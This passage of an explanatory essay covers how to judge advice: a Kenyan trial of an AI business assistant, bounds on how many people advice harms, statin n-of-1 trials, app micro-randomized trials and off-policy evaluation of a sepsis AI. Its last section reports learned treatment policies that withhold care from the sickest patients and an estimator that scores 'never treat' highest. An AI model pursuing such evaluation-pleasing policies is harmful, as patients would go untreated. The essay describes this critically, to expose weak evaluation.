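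The loss is better established than the gain, because revenue varies so much among high performers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states the 15% gain as a fact. The more cautious wording in the published abstract, that high performers "may have benefited", fits the evidence better.

A loss here means doing worse than similar owners without the assistant. Average monthly profit across the whole experiment rose by about a third, from 19,550 to 25,844 shillings. A low performer could therefore have earned more than before and recommended the assistant to a friend, yet still have earned less than they would have without it.

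### Was the split planned?

Researchers who divide a trial's participants in enough ways will find a difference somewhere by chance. If the advice affected nobody, three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and 20 tests would do so 64% of the time.

Otis and colleagues had planned this split. They registered their analysis on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner completed the first follow-up survey. The plan named three ways to divide the owners, and the appendix corrects for all three by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest:

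corrected p = p × number of tests ÷ rank

| Split | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier performance | 0.01 | 0.01 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.03 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.24 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.36 |
| Frequent use of ChatGPT | 0.52 | 0.52 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.52 |

The difference by earlier performance remains after the correction, but the correction doesn't account for the choice among the four versions of the index that the plan listed. The two versions that used a transformation similar to a logarithm gave the weakest results. Otis and colleagues object that this transformation turns a revenue of zero into an extreme value, which is a reasonable argument, but the plan had not ruled those versions out.

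The direction of the result was surprising because earlier experiments with narrower tasks, such as writing or customer support, had found that AI helped the weakest workers most. Later evidence doesn't clearly support either pattern for businesses. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, found little evidence that effects differed between small and large sellers. But it tested tools on a sales platform, and nobody had to choose among suggestions about how to run a business.

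A proper replication would give owners open-ended advice and register the expected loss for low performers in advance. It would also need more high performers to confirm their gain. The draft's interval for high performers, from −0.02 to 0.38, implies a standard error of about 0.10. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.19 requires a standard error of 0.19 ÷ 2.8 = 0.068, which would take about 700 high performers, compared with 318 in this experiment.

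### Similar questions, similar answers, different changes

The conversation logs show little difference in how the two halves used the assistant. The last two rows of the table compare owners with and without the assistant, using surveys in which owners described changes to their businesses.

| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the assistant anything | 90% | 86% |
| Messages sent (median) | 9 | 8 |
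| Suggestions received (median) | 15 | 15 |
| Average words per answer | 168 | 166 |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% without AI, 53% with it | 55% without AI, 50% with it (not significant) |
| Mentioned the AI | 1% without AI, 2% with it (not significant) | 1% without AI, 11% with it |

The topics were similar too. For the 2024 draft, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict from owners' questions whether they were high or low performers. It was right 49.2% of the time, whereas always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. It did no better when given the assistant's answers instead of the questions.

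Low performers with the assistant more often cut prices or advertised, while high performers described more specific changes. For example, an internet café rented out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Otis and colleagues conclude that high performers were better at picking the suggestions that suited their businesses.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the split itself, because nobody randomly assigned owners to follow particular suggestions. The figures on discounts also don't fully fit it. The assistant raised low performers' use of discounts and advertising to about the level that high performers had already reached without it, so these measures can't be bad for every business. The count of discounts is also crude, because it flags any text containing "reduc", so an owner who wrote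 about reducing debts would count as offering discounts.

If only the 11% of high performers who mentioned the AI had benefited, their results would have had to more than double to produce an average gain of 15%. Others probably benefited without mentioning it, since the survey didn't ask about AI, or part of the gain is due to chance.

In an earlier draft, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues explained the losses differently, writing that low performers had asked for help with harder problems, such as impending bankruptcy. Later versions drop this explanation and report no meaningful difference between the questions low and high performers asked.

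### The advice, the match or the choice

One conversation in the appendix shows how hard it is to tell what is at fault. A milk seller from the lower half had raised prices after the supplier raised theirs, and was losing customers. The assistant's suggestions included a free eleventh litre for anyone who bought ten.

The same suggestion could be sensible for one seller and very harmful to another, depending on their profit margins. If a seller pays 50 shillings a litre and charges 60, ten litres earn a profit of 100 shillings and the free litre costs 50, so the offer halves the profit on each large order. If a seller pays 30 and charges 60, ten litres earn a profit of 300 shillings and the free litre costs 30, so the offer takes a tenth of the profit.

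In this example, quality depends on how well the advice fits the business. The assistant could have improved the fit by asking what the seller paid for milk. Its instructions were to find out about the business before making suggestions, but in this conversation it went straight to a list. When the seller later said that selling yoghurt hadn't worked, it suggested cheese and ice cream, among other ideas, without asking why the yoghurt had failed.

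The owner's choice also matters, because nobody has to follow all five suggestions. Yet an adviser who gives an unranked list leaves the hardest part of the decision to the client. If developers know that struggling owners tend to choose price cuts, they can make the assistant check the profit margin first, which could improve results without any change in the owners' judgment. Rating an assistant for a particular kind of user therefore makes more sense than giving its advice a single score. A panel that read only the answers might well have given the advice to both halves the same score, because the answers were so similar.

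The experiment randomized access to the assistant, so its estimates combine the advice, the match and the choice. A further trial could separate them by dividing low performers into three groups:

- The first gets the usual list.
- The second gets the same list, but an experienced local adviser marks the best suggestion.
- The third uses an assistant that must ask about costs and prices before answering.

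Poor choices would be the likely cause if the loss disappeared in the second group, whereas a loss that disappeared only in the third would mean the assistant had too little information about the businesses. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap.

### How many people the advice harmed

The split shows that the assistant hurt low performers on average, but it doesn't show how many of them it hurt. An average loss of 10% could mean that every owner earned 10% less, or that one in ten lost everything and the rest lost nothing. Some low performers may have gained.

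Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what a trial can reveal about the share of people harmed. Take a simple outcome, such as whether a business makes a profit. An owner is harmed if the business would succeed without the advice but fails with it. Suppose half of the businesses succeed with the advice and half without it. At least three different situations would produce this result among 100 owners:

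| What would happen to the business | Nobody affected | Some affected | Everybody affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with the advice | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Succeeds only without the advice (harmed) | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Fails either way | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In every column, 50 businesses succeed with the advice and 50 without it. The share harmed can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and the trial can't show where in that range it falls, because it records how each business does either with the advice or without it, but not both. A larger trial would estimate the two success rates more precisely but leave the range just as wide.

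For other success rates, let p₀ be the share that succeeds without the advice and p₁ the share that succeeds with it. The bounds are:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower bound holds because only businesses harmed by the advice can lower the success rate. The upper bound holds because a harmed business is one that would succeed without the advice and fail with it, so the share harmed can't exceed the share that would succeed without the advice or the share that would fail with it.

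Subgroups narrow the range. Suppose the success rates of the two halves are:

| Group | Success without advice | Success with advice | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 20% | 10% | 10% to 20% |
| High performers | 80% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| All owners | 50% | 50% | 5% to 15% |

The last range is the average of the two above it because the groups are the same size. Knowing how each business did before the trial narrows the range's width from 50 percentage points to 10. We can also now tell that the advice harmed somebody, which we couldn't tell from the overall success rates.

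Dividing the owners further by trade, location or experience could narrow the range again. But Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only if, in every group, all members would have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. Small groups also make the success rates uncertain. Dividing the 640 Kenyan owners by performance, gender, ChatGPT use and four types of business would leave an average of 20 in each group, and only about ten would have the assistant.

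For the 2024 draft, the researchers used machine learning to combine many characteristics and sort the owners by predicted benefit. The top half gained 0.35 standard deviations on average and the bottom half lost 0.27, a wider gap than splitting by earlier performance alone produced. The share of high performers was 34 percentage points larger in the top half, which implies that roughly a third of all high performers were in the bottom half. Good past results therefore do not reliably predict whether a particular owner will benefit.

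An agency could still use the subgroups to decide who gets the assistant. In the invented example, offering it only to high performers would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 55%, and the advice would harm at most 5% of all owners instead of 15%. But these figures leave out any effect on competitors. One owner in the experiment ran a fast food stall beside a minibus terminus and asked how to get ahead of the stalls nearby. If the advice worked, some of the extra profit may have come from those stalls.

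## Statins tested on one patient at a time

The experiment in Kenya couldn't show which owners the advice harmed. An n-of-1 trial comes closer to measuring the effect on one person, because that person tries each option several times in random order. Two British teams used n-of-1 trials to test whether statins, which lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks, were making patients feel ill. Many people stop taking statins because of muscle pain or tiredness, yet placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) point out in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* that such results do little to reassure someone who has symptoms.

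### Twelve bottles in random order

The SAMSON trial enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each person got 12 bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained statins, four contained identical-looking placebos and four were empty. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were which. Participants scored their symptoms every day in a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (worst imaginable). They could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable. Forty-nine people completed all 12 months.

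| Type of month | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| No tablet | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 15.4 |
| Statin | 16.3 |

Wood, Howard and Finegold (2020), in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment*, summarised the result as a nocebo ratio. A nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm. The ratio compares the extra symptoms on placebo with the extra symptoms on the statin:

nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablet) ÷ (statin − no tablet) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 = 0.89

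The published figure is 0.90 (the difference is due to rounding), so on average placebo tablets caused about 90% as many extra symptoms as statin tablets. The symptoms were real, and 31 of the 60 participants stopped their tablets early in at least one month. Participants stopped early in 22% of the statin months and 17% of the placebo months.

The empty bottles made this conclusion possible. If the trial had compared only statin and placebo, equal scores could have meant that participants had the same aches whether or not they took tablets.

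The ratio of 0.90 is imprecise. Symptom scores averaged 0.9 points higher in statin months than in placebo months (p = 0.39), which implies a standard error of about 1 point. The true average difference could therefore range from 1 point lower to 3 points higher on the statin. Even at 3 points, the ratio would be about 0.7, so most of the extra symptoms would still come from taking a tablet, at least for people whose symptoms start quickly and who take this statin at this dose.

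### Why the planned ratio failed

The researchers and their patient advisers had planned to calculate a ratio for each participant and then average the ratios. The average was 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62.3 to 66.7. They had assumed that everyone who had stopped taking statins would feel clearly worse on them than without them. Some participants felt about the same or better, so the denominators of their ratios were close to zero or negative.

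An invented example with three patients shows what happens:

| Patient | No tablet | Placebo | Statin | Nocebo ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 22 | 15 ÷ 17 = 0.88 |
| B | 10 | 18 | 20 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6.1 | 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 |
| Average score | 7.0 | 15.3 | 16.0 | 8.3 ÷ 9.0 = 0.92 |

The average of the three ratios is 7.2, almost entirely because of Patient C, who hardly reacts to either tablet. If C had scored 5.9 on the statin instead of 6.1, C's ratio would be −20 and the average −6.1, but the ratio in the last row would barely change. An independent statistician therefore advised the researchers to average the scores and then divide, which gave 0.90.

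The researchers changed their analysis after the data were in, which is usually suspect because it lets researchers pick the version they like. This change is less suspect because they made it for an arithmetic reason and published both results, and the three averages support the same conclusion without any ratio. But it replaced a measure of individual effects with a measure of the average effect, which a conventional trial could also have estimated.

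### What the patients learned

The averages don't show how much individual participants differed, even among three who had all blamed the statin for their symptoms. One had essentially no side effects all year, despite having given up two statin regimens before. Another had intense symptoms even in the months with empty bottles. A third felt ill on both kinds of tablet.

Ordinary trial and error would have confirmed that belief. People tend to stop their tablets when they feel worst, and would often have improved anyway. They tend to restart when they feel well, so any change is likely to be for the worse. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when someone stopped a statin and 60% of those when someone stopped a placebo. Quick relief is therefore poor evidence that the drug caused the symptoms. An AI system that tells a user to give up coffee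 for a week and see what happens is recommending the same kind of unreliable experiment.

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of intolerable side effects. Another 25 had no plans to restart, and 18 of them gave side effects as the reason. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have restarted after an ordinary talk with a doctor. But none of the 60 intended to go back to statins when they joined, so the trial probably persuaded some of them.

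*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, StatinWISE, which recruited 200 people who had stopped taking statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. The researchers gave them a statin for three two-month periods and a placebo for three, in random order. Among the 151 people with scores for both, symptoms averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher), so a large average side effect is very unlikely. The trial had no months without tablets, so it couldn't separate nocebo effects from aches that participants would have had anyway.

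At the end, 113 participants received their own results. Seventeen had averaged at least one point worse on the statin than on the placebo, and the researchers told them that the statin might be contributing to their symptoms. Nine of the 17 still planned to take statins again, compared with 65 of the other 96. Some of the 17 may not have been sensitive to statins, because chance alone will push some people's averages a point apart. Counting the people who scored at least one point worse on the placebo, which contains no drug, would be a simple way to check how often this happens.

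### A model for one person

Even an n-of-1 trial never shows the same month with and without the tablet. It compares different months, and the months may differ for other reasons. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, sets out the main complications one at a time, and a single model can combine them. Let y(t) be a patient's average score in period t, and let x(t) be 1 if the patient took the treatment in that period and 0 if not:

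y(t) = a + b × x(t) + c × t + d × x(t − 1) + r × y(t − 1) + chance

Here a is the starting level and b is the effect of the treatment, which is what the patient wants to know. The other three terms represent problems that can distort it:

- **Period (c):** The condition may change over time. If an injury heals by one point a month, a patient who takes a drug for four months and then a placebo for four will score 4 points better on the placebo, even if the drug does nothing. A random order makes this less likely.
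- **Carry-over (d):** A treatment may still be working after the patient stops. Suppose a drug adds 8 points, and 4 of them remain in the following month. If drug and placebo months alternate, starting with the drug, every placebo month is 4 points too high and the effect appears to be 4 instead of 8. In a random order, about half of the drug months and half of the placebo months follow a drug month. Carry-over then raises both averages by about 2 points, so the effect still appears to be close to 8.
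- **Serial correlation (r):** Bad days come in runs. If the scores of neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, which fades as the days get further apart, 30 daily scores say about as much about the patient's usual level as four independent ones.

Researchers can reduce carry-over with a washout, a gap that lets the first treatment wear off. StatinWISE achieved much the same by counting only the scores from the last week of each two-month period.

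The model has five unknown numbers, and a patient may provide data from only eight or twelve periods, so the result can depend on which terms the analyst includes. In an experiment that Daza describes, researchers tested on themselves whether sleeping at most four hours raised their blood sugar the next day. They followed each short night with two nights of normal sleep. In the first analysis, which used eight periods from one person, the researchers found a small rise with a p-value of 0.02. After they adjusted the model, the p-value was 0.66.

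### An eight-point effect lost in the noise

Suppose a statin really does raise one patient's symptoms by 8 points. The patient takes the statin for four months and a placebo for four, and the monthly scores have a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to the tablets. Even without carry-over or serial correlation, the standard error of the difference is:

√(10² ÷ 4 + 10² ÷ 4) = √50 = 7.1

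If the patient's results happen to show exactly 8 points, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 22. The patient can't tell whether the statin does harm, does nothing or helps. A trial like this would detect the effect only about one time in five. The sample size formula from the Kenyan clinics gives the number of months needed for an 80% chance:

n = 7.84 × (10² + 10²) ÷ 8² ≈ 25 months on each option

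Fifty months is more than four years. More daily scores would hardly help, because the noise comes from differences between months. Shorter periods would help if the effect appears within days and each week varies independently of the last, because 50 weeks would then give as much information as 50 months.

Averaging over 60 such patients reduces the standard error from 7.1 points to 7.1 ÷ √60 = 0.9 points, if the effect is the same for all of them. SAMSON therefore provides much stronger evidence about its participants as a group than about any one of them.

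### Borrowing strength from other patients

A hierarchical model combines a patient's own result with the results of others. It assumes that the patients' true effects differ, but that they cluster around a group average. The estimate for one person is then:

personal estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

w = (spread of true effects)² ÷ [(spread of true effects)² + (standard error of own result)²]

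Suppose the group average is 1 point, the true effects have a standard deviation of 4, and the patient's own result is 8 with a standard error of 7.1. Then the weight on the patient's own result is w = 16 ÷ (16 + 50) = 0.24, and the personal estimate is 0.24 × 8 + 0.76 × 1 = 2.7 points. Its standard error is 3.5, about half that of the patient's own result. Both statin trials used models that allowed the effect to vary between participants in this way.

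The extra precision comes from assuming that the patient resembles the others. If this patient is one of the few whom statins really make 8 points worse, the model pulls the estimate too far towards the average. Daza quotes the writer Todd Rose's warning that an average can hide what matters most about an individual. The reference class problem also arises again, because somebody has to choose the group, and the average for people whose symptoms began within two weeks of starting statins may differ from the average for all users.

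The more data a patient supplies, the more the model treats that patient as unique. With 25 months on each option, w would rise to 0.67 and the estimate to 5.7 points. For anyone with only a few months of scores, the estimate is based mostly on other people's data.

### Which kinds of advice qualify

According to Barr, Marois and colleagues (2015), in *The PREEMPT study*, n-of-1 trials suit chronic, stable conditions and treatments that start working quickly and wear off quickly. The person must also be able to switch back and forth. Ideally, the person shouldn't know which option is in use. Ten pieces of advice that an AI system might give meet these conditions to very different degrees:

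| Advice | Stable problem | Quick, reversible effect | Repeatable | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink decaf after noon to sleep better | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Keep a fixed bedtime | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Avoid a food that may upset the bowel | usually | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Change painkillers for a bad back | usually | yes | yes | with a pharmacist's help |
| Take a short walk when tense | usually | yes | yes | no |
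| Take blood pressure tablets | yes | blood pressure yes, strokes no | blood pressure only | yes |
| Offer a discount in a shop | partly | partly | yes | customers only |
| Apologise first after a quarrel | no | no | rarely | no |
| Accept a new job | no | no | no | no |
| Get divorced | no | no | no | no |

The first five are good candidates. Software already exists for some of them, and *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights* (2026) lists SleepCoacher for sleep, TummyTrials for foods that trigger irritable bowel syndrome, and StudyU for designing other trials of this kind.

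Blood pressure tablets and discounts only partly qualify. A patient can test whether a tablet lowers their blood pressure, but needs large trials to know how much that reduces the risk of a stroke. A shopkeeper can offer a discount every other week, but customers may stock up during the discount week and stay away the next, an effect called carry-over. Following any of the last three pieces of advice changes the situation the person would have to return to.

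Most everyday advice can't be blinded, since people know, for example, when they went to bed. This is a serious problem for self-reported outcomes. In SAMSON, placebo tablets raised symptom scores by 7.4 points, and people who hope an AI's sleep routine will work may similarly report better sleep. Measuring sleep with a wearable sensor or comparing two routines that the person finds equally promising would reduce the problem.

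### Randomizing each prompt from an app

Apps that send frequent advice can randomize every message in a micro-randomized trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes such a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to move. Five times a day for six weeks, the app randomly assigned each of 37 participants a suggestion to take a short walk (30% chance), a suggestion to stand up and move briefly (30%), or no message (40%). It skipped the assignment if the person seemed to be driving or was already walking. A wristband counted steps for the 30 minutes after each assignment.

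About 80% of the moments were suitable, so 37 people provided about 6,200 random draws. The suggestions raised step counts over the next half hour on average, and suggestions to take a walk raised them more than the others did, according to earlier research cited in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024).

A lasting benefit is harder to show. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) estimated how one suggestion during the first five weeks affected average daily steps in the sixth. The estimate was 69 extra steps a day, with a 95% interval from 107 fewer to 245 more. Suggestions near the start seemed to have a larger effect, but chance could explain that too. People may also walk more right after a prompt and less later in the day, in which case the half-hour count would overstate the benefit.

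Daza stresses that the two designs answer different questions. A micro-randomized trial usually estimates the average effect of a prompt across people, whereas an n-of-1 trial estimates the average effect across periods for one person. The same data can sometimes serve both purposes. One HeartSteps participant had about 168 suitable moments, roughly 101 with a suggestion and 67 without. If that person's half-hourly step counts had a standard deviation of 400, the standard error of the difference would be:

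400 × √(1/101 + 1/67) ≈ 63 steps

Someone who took a three-minute walk of about 300 steps after every suggestion would see a clear effect, but someone who did so after only one in four would average 75 extra steps per suggestion, too few to show a clear effect.

Results from a group can also give an app a starting point for each new user, as in a hierarchical model. In the ADAPT trial, cardiac rehabilitation patients receive randomized activity suggestions for about three months. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses data from ADAPT to set the initial assumptions of an algorithm that will adjust to each participant in a later trial.

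### Do patients benefit from testing themselves?

Measuring an individual effect is useful to patients only if it leads to better choices. Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues tested whether it does in the PREEMPT trial, reported in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, with 215 people who had chronic muscle or joint pain. The researchers randomly assigned 108 of them to use an app to compare two treatments that they chose with their clinician, such as two painkillers, or a painkiller and massage. These patients alternated between the two treatments for 4 to 12 weeks. The other 107 received their usual care.

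After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The n-of-1 group scored 1.36 points better on a scale from 41 to 78, with a 95% interval from 2.91 points better to 0.19 worse, so chance could explain the difference. The clearest benefit was that patients in the n-of-1 group felt more involved in decisions about their medicines.

A follow-up of 87 people who completed their trials suggests why the benefit was small. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021) found that only 24% of the trials showed a statistically clear difference in pain between the two treatments. Of the 62 people who started with a preference, nine got a result that confirmed it and three got a result that contradicted it, but none of those three switched to the other treatment. About three quarters of the people with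 an unclear result still had a definite preference afterwards.

A clear result could therefore have given at most 12 of the 87 a reason to choose differently: the three whose preference was wrong and nine who had been undecided. Even if all 12 had followed their results and improved by 5 points each, the group's average would have improved by only 0.7 points (12 × 5 ÷ 87), which PREEMPT was too small to detect.

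Other research doesn't settle whether n-of-1 trials improve on usual care. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies that compared the two, eight of them with published results. Only one showed a benefit on its main outcome, which was how well parents accepted a drug for their children's attention disorder. That study did not truly randomize the children. Some studies found benefits on secondary outcomes, such as less use of medicines. At most one study reached its planned size, and the review concludes that larger trials are needed. It would help if those trials enrolled patients who are undecided and willing to act on the result.

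### Testing an AI system's suggestions

In *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI model suggest treatments and the patient test the most promising ones in an n-of-1 trial. Their invented patient, Alice, has 12 migraine days a month. The model ranks four options and gives each a probability of being the best for her. Regular sleep (32%) and magnesium (30%) exceed a threshold of 25%, so Alice tests them against a placebo. She tries each of the three for two periods of two weeks, in random order.

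The proposal limits such tests by risk. People could try lifestyle changes and supplements after giving informed consent, and common medicines under clinical supervision. It rules out self-experiments with surgery or chemotherapy.

The invented result gives a 90% probability that magnesium prevents at least two of Alice's migraine days a month. Twelve weeks of data could rarely support that probability on their own. If each day independently carries a 40% risk of migraine, the standard error of the difference between magnesium and placebo is about 4 days a month. Alice would have to record roughly 7 fewer migraine days a month on magnesium than on placebo to reach 90% from her own data.

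A smaller improvement could still produce 90%, because the proposal combines Alice's data with the AI model's forecast, much as a hierarchical model uses the group average. Combining them may help her choose a treatment, but it would be a circular test of the AI's advice, since the forecast being tested would be part of the evidence. An evaluator should therefore analyse the trial data without the forecast.

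The evaluator could also judge the adviser by pooling results from many users. Suppose 200 people each compare the option an AI recommends with the one they would otherwise have chosen, for four periods each. With the same noise as in the statin example and true effects that vary between people with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average benefit would have a standard error of √(50 + 16) ÷ √200 ≈ 0.6 points. An average benefit of 2 points would be clear, even though hardly any of the 200 could be sure about their own result. Dropouts could still bias the average, and 43% of participants in StatinWISE did not complete the trial.

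## Sepsis treatment judged from old records

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The illness can kill within days, so a patient can't try two treatments in turn, as the people in the statin trials did. Intensive care doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors often disagree about how much of each to give and when to start, and the wrong dose of either can do harm.

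Hospitals have detailed records of thousands of sepsis patients. Each record shows how ill the patient was, what treatment the doctors gave and whether the patient survived. If an AI system would have chosen a different treatment, the record can't show what would have happened. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how patients would have done under a different policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each treatment for a patient in a given condition.

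### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced a program called the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and used 48 measurements to sort the patient's condition in each period into one of 750 states. They combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor to define 25 possible treatments. The program used records from most of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital to learn how patients in each state fared after each treatment. It then calculated which choices led most often to survival.

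The researchers tested the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. Survival scored +100 and death −100. The doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI's 84.5. These values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%, but both rates are somewhat too high because the scoring discounts later outcomes. Preventing most of these deaths by adjusting two treatments would be a historic advance, so the estimate needs close examination.

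Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* quoted a senior researcher as saying the system could learn the best option for each patient at that moment. The estimate couldn't show that, because it is an average over many patients.

### How old records can stand for new decisions

The estimate uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to records where the doctors happened to do what the AI recommends, so that these records represent all patients.

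In an invented hospital, doctors decide once for each of 1,000 patients whether to give a vasopressor. They give it to 10% of the moderately ill and 80% of the severely ill. The AI would give it to all of the severely ill and to nobody else.

| Condition | Treatment given | Records | Survivors | Weight | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 720 | 684 | 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 | 760 |
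| Moderate | vasopressor | 80 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | none | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | vasopressor | 160 | 96 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 872 | | 880 |

The AI would not give the drug to any of the 800 moderately ill patients. The doctors made the same choice for only 720 of them, so each of those records counts as 1.11 patients. An estimated 88.0% of patients would survive under the AI's policy, compared with 87.2% under the doctors'.

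The weight is the AI's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. To see why this works, take patients in one state. Let b(a) be the doctors' probability of choosing treatment a, e(a) the AI's probability, and R(a) the average result of that treatment. Treatment a makes up a share b(a) of the records, so:

average of weight × result = sum over treatments of b(a) × [e(a) ÷ b(a)] × R(a) = sum over treatments of e(a) × R(a)

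The doctors' probabilities cancel, and what remains is the average result if the AI had chosen.

A real stay involves many decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula. Each record's weight w is the product of the ratios for all its decisions:

w = [e(a₁) ÷ b(a₁)] × [e(a₂) ÷ b(a₂)] × … × [e(a_T) ÷ b(a_T)]

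estimated value = sum of w × R over all records ÷ number of records

Here T is the number of decisions, R is the final result, and each probability is for the patient's state at that moment.

### What the records must contain

The cancellation works only under certain assumptions. One is overlap, which means that in every state the doctors must sometimes have chosen what the AI recommends. If they never did, there are no records to reweight.

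Another assumption is that the doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices that also affected survival, which would cause confounding. Suppose the 40 severely ill patients who got no vasopressor looked better at the bedside than their measurements suggested, and 80% of them would have survived with the drug. Under the AI's policy, 128 of the 200 severely ill patients would then survive, but the estimate from the weighted records would be 120.

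Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) write in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that this second assumption is almost always violated when nobody knows exactly how the past decisions were made. For example, emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, and an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics. The error grows with the number of decisions because the ratios multiply. If a hidden factor made each ratio 10% too large, a weight would be about 3.5 times its correct value after 13 decisions (1.1¹³). Namkoong and colleagues can calculate useful worst-case limits if hidden factors affect only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. If hidden factors affect every decision, even a small influence can heavily bias the estimate.

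The states must also retain everything that matters about the patient. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and trained a treatment policy on them, then repeated this from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The data and the learning method were the same each time, so most of the recommendations depended on an arbitrary step in preparing the data.

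### A hundred records worth four

Even when the assumptions hold, a few records can have almost all the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Suppose one record out of 100 has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1 each. The effective sample size is 199² ÷ (100² + 99) = 39,601 ÷ 10,099 = 3.9, so the 100 records carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

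The outcome of one heavily weighted patient can greatly change the estimate. In a group where 99 patients have a weight of 1 each and one has a weight of 100, 80 of the 99 might survive. If the heavily weighted patient also survived, the weighted survival rate would be 180 ÷ 199, or 90%. If that patient died, it would be 80 ÷ 199, or 40%.

Long stays produce such weights quickly. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay had 13 four-hour periods. If doctors chose the AI's treatment 80% of the time at each of 13 decisions, and the decisions were independent, they would agree with it throughout in only 0.8¹³ = 5.5% of records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received what the learned policy recommended at every step, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 periods. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only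 167 patients. These counts include every record with any weight, so the effective sample size by the formula above can't be larger.

One common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which keeps a simple weighted average within the possible range. Without this step, Gottesman and colleagues got values many orders of magnitude outside a scale from −100 to 100. But this division biases the estimate when few records have much weight.

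The other remedy is to soften the policy. The AI Clinician's developers evaluated a version that chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and another treatment 1% of the time, so that no record had a weight of zero. This helps little, because if the other 24 treatments share the 1% equally, a single disagreement makes a record count about 1/2,400 as much as one that agrees, other things being equal.

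### How withholding treatment can score well

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, found that an AI can learn a dangerous policy from such records. The policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment with death. Hardly any records show what happens when such patients go untreated. The program therefore rated options that doctors had rarely or never tried as possibly better than treatments with known poor results.

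An evaluation can reward this mistake instead of catching it. One of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tested gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. Suppose the doctors at the invented hospital had given vasopressors to every severely ill patient. The only records consistent with "never treat" would then be those of moderately ill patients, 95% of whom survived, so the severely ill, whom the policy would harm most, would not affect its score. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give the policy an estimated survival rate of 95%, well above the 88% for the AI's sensible policy.

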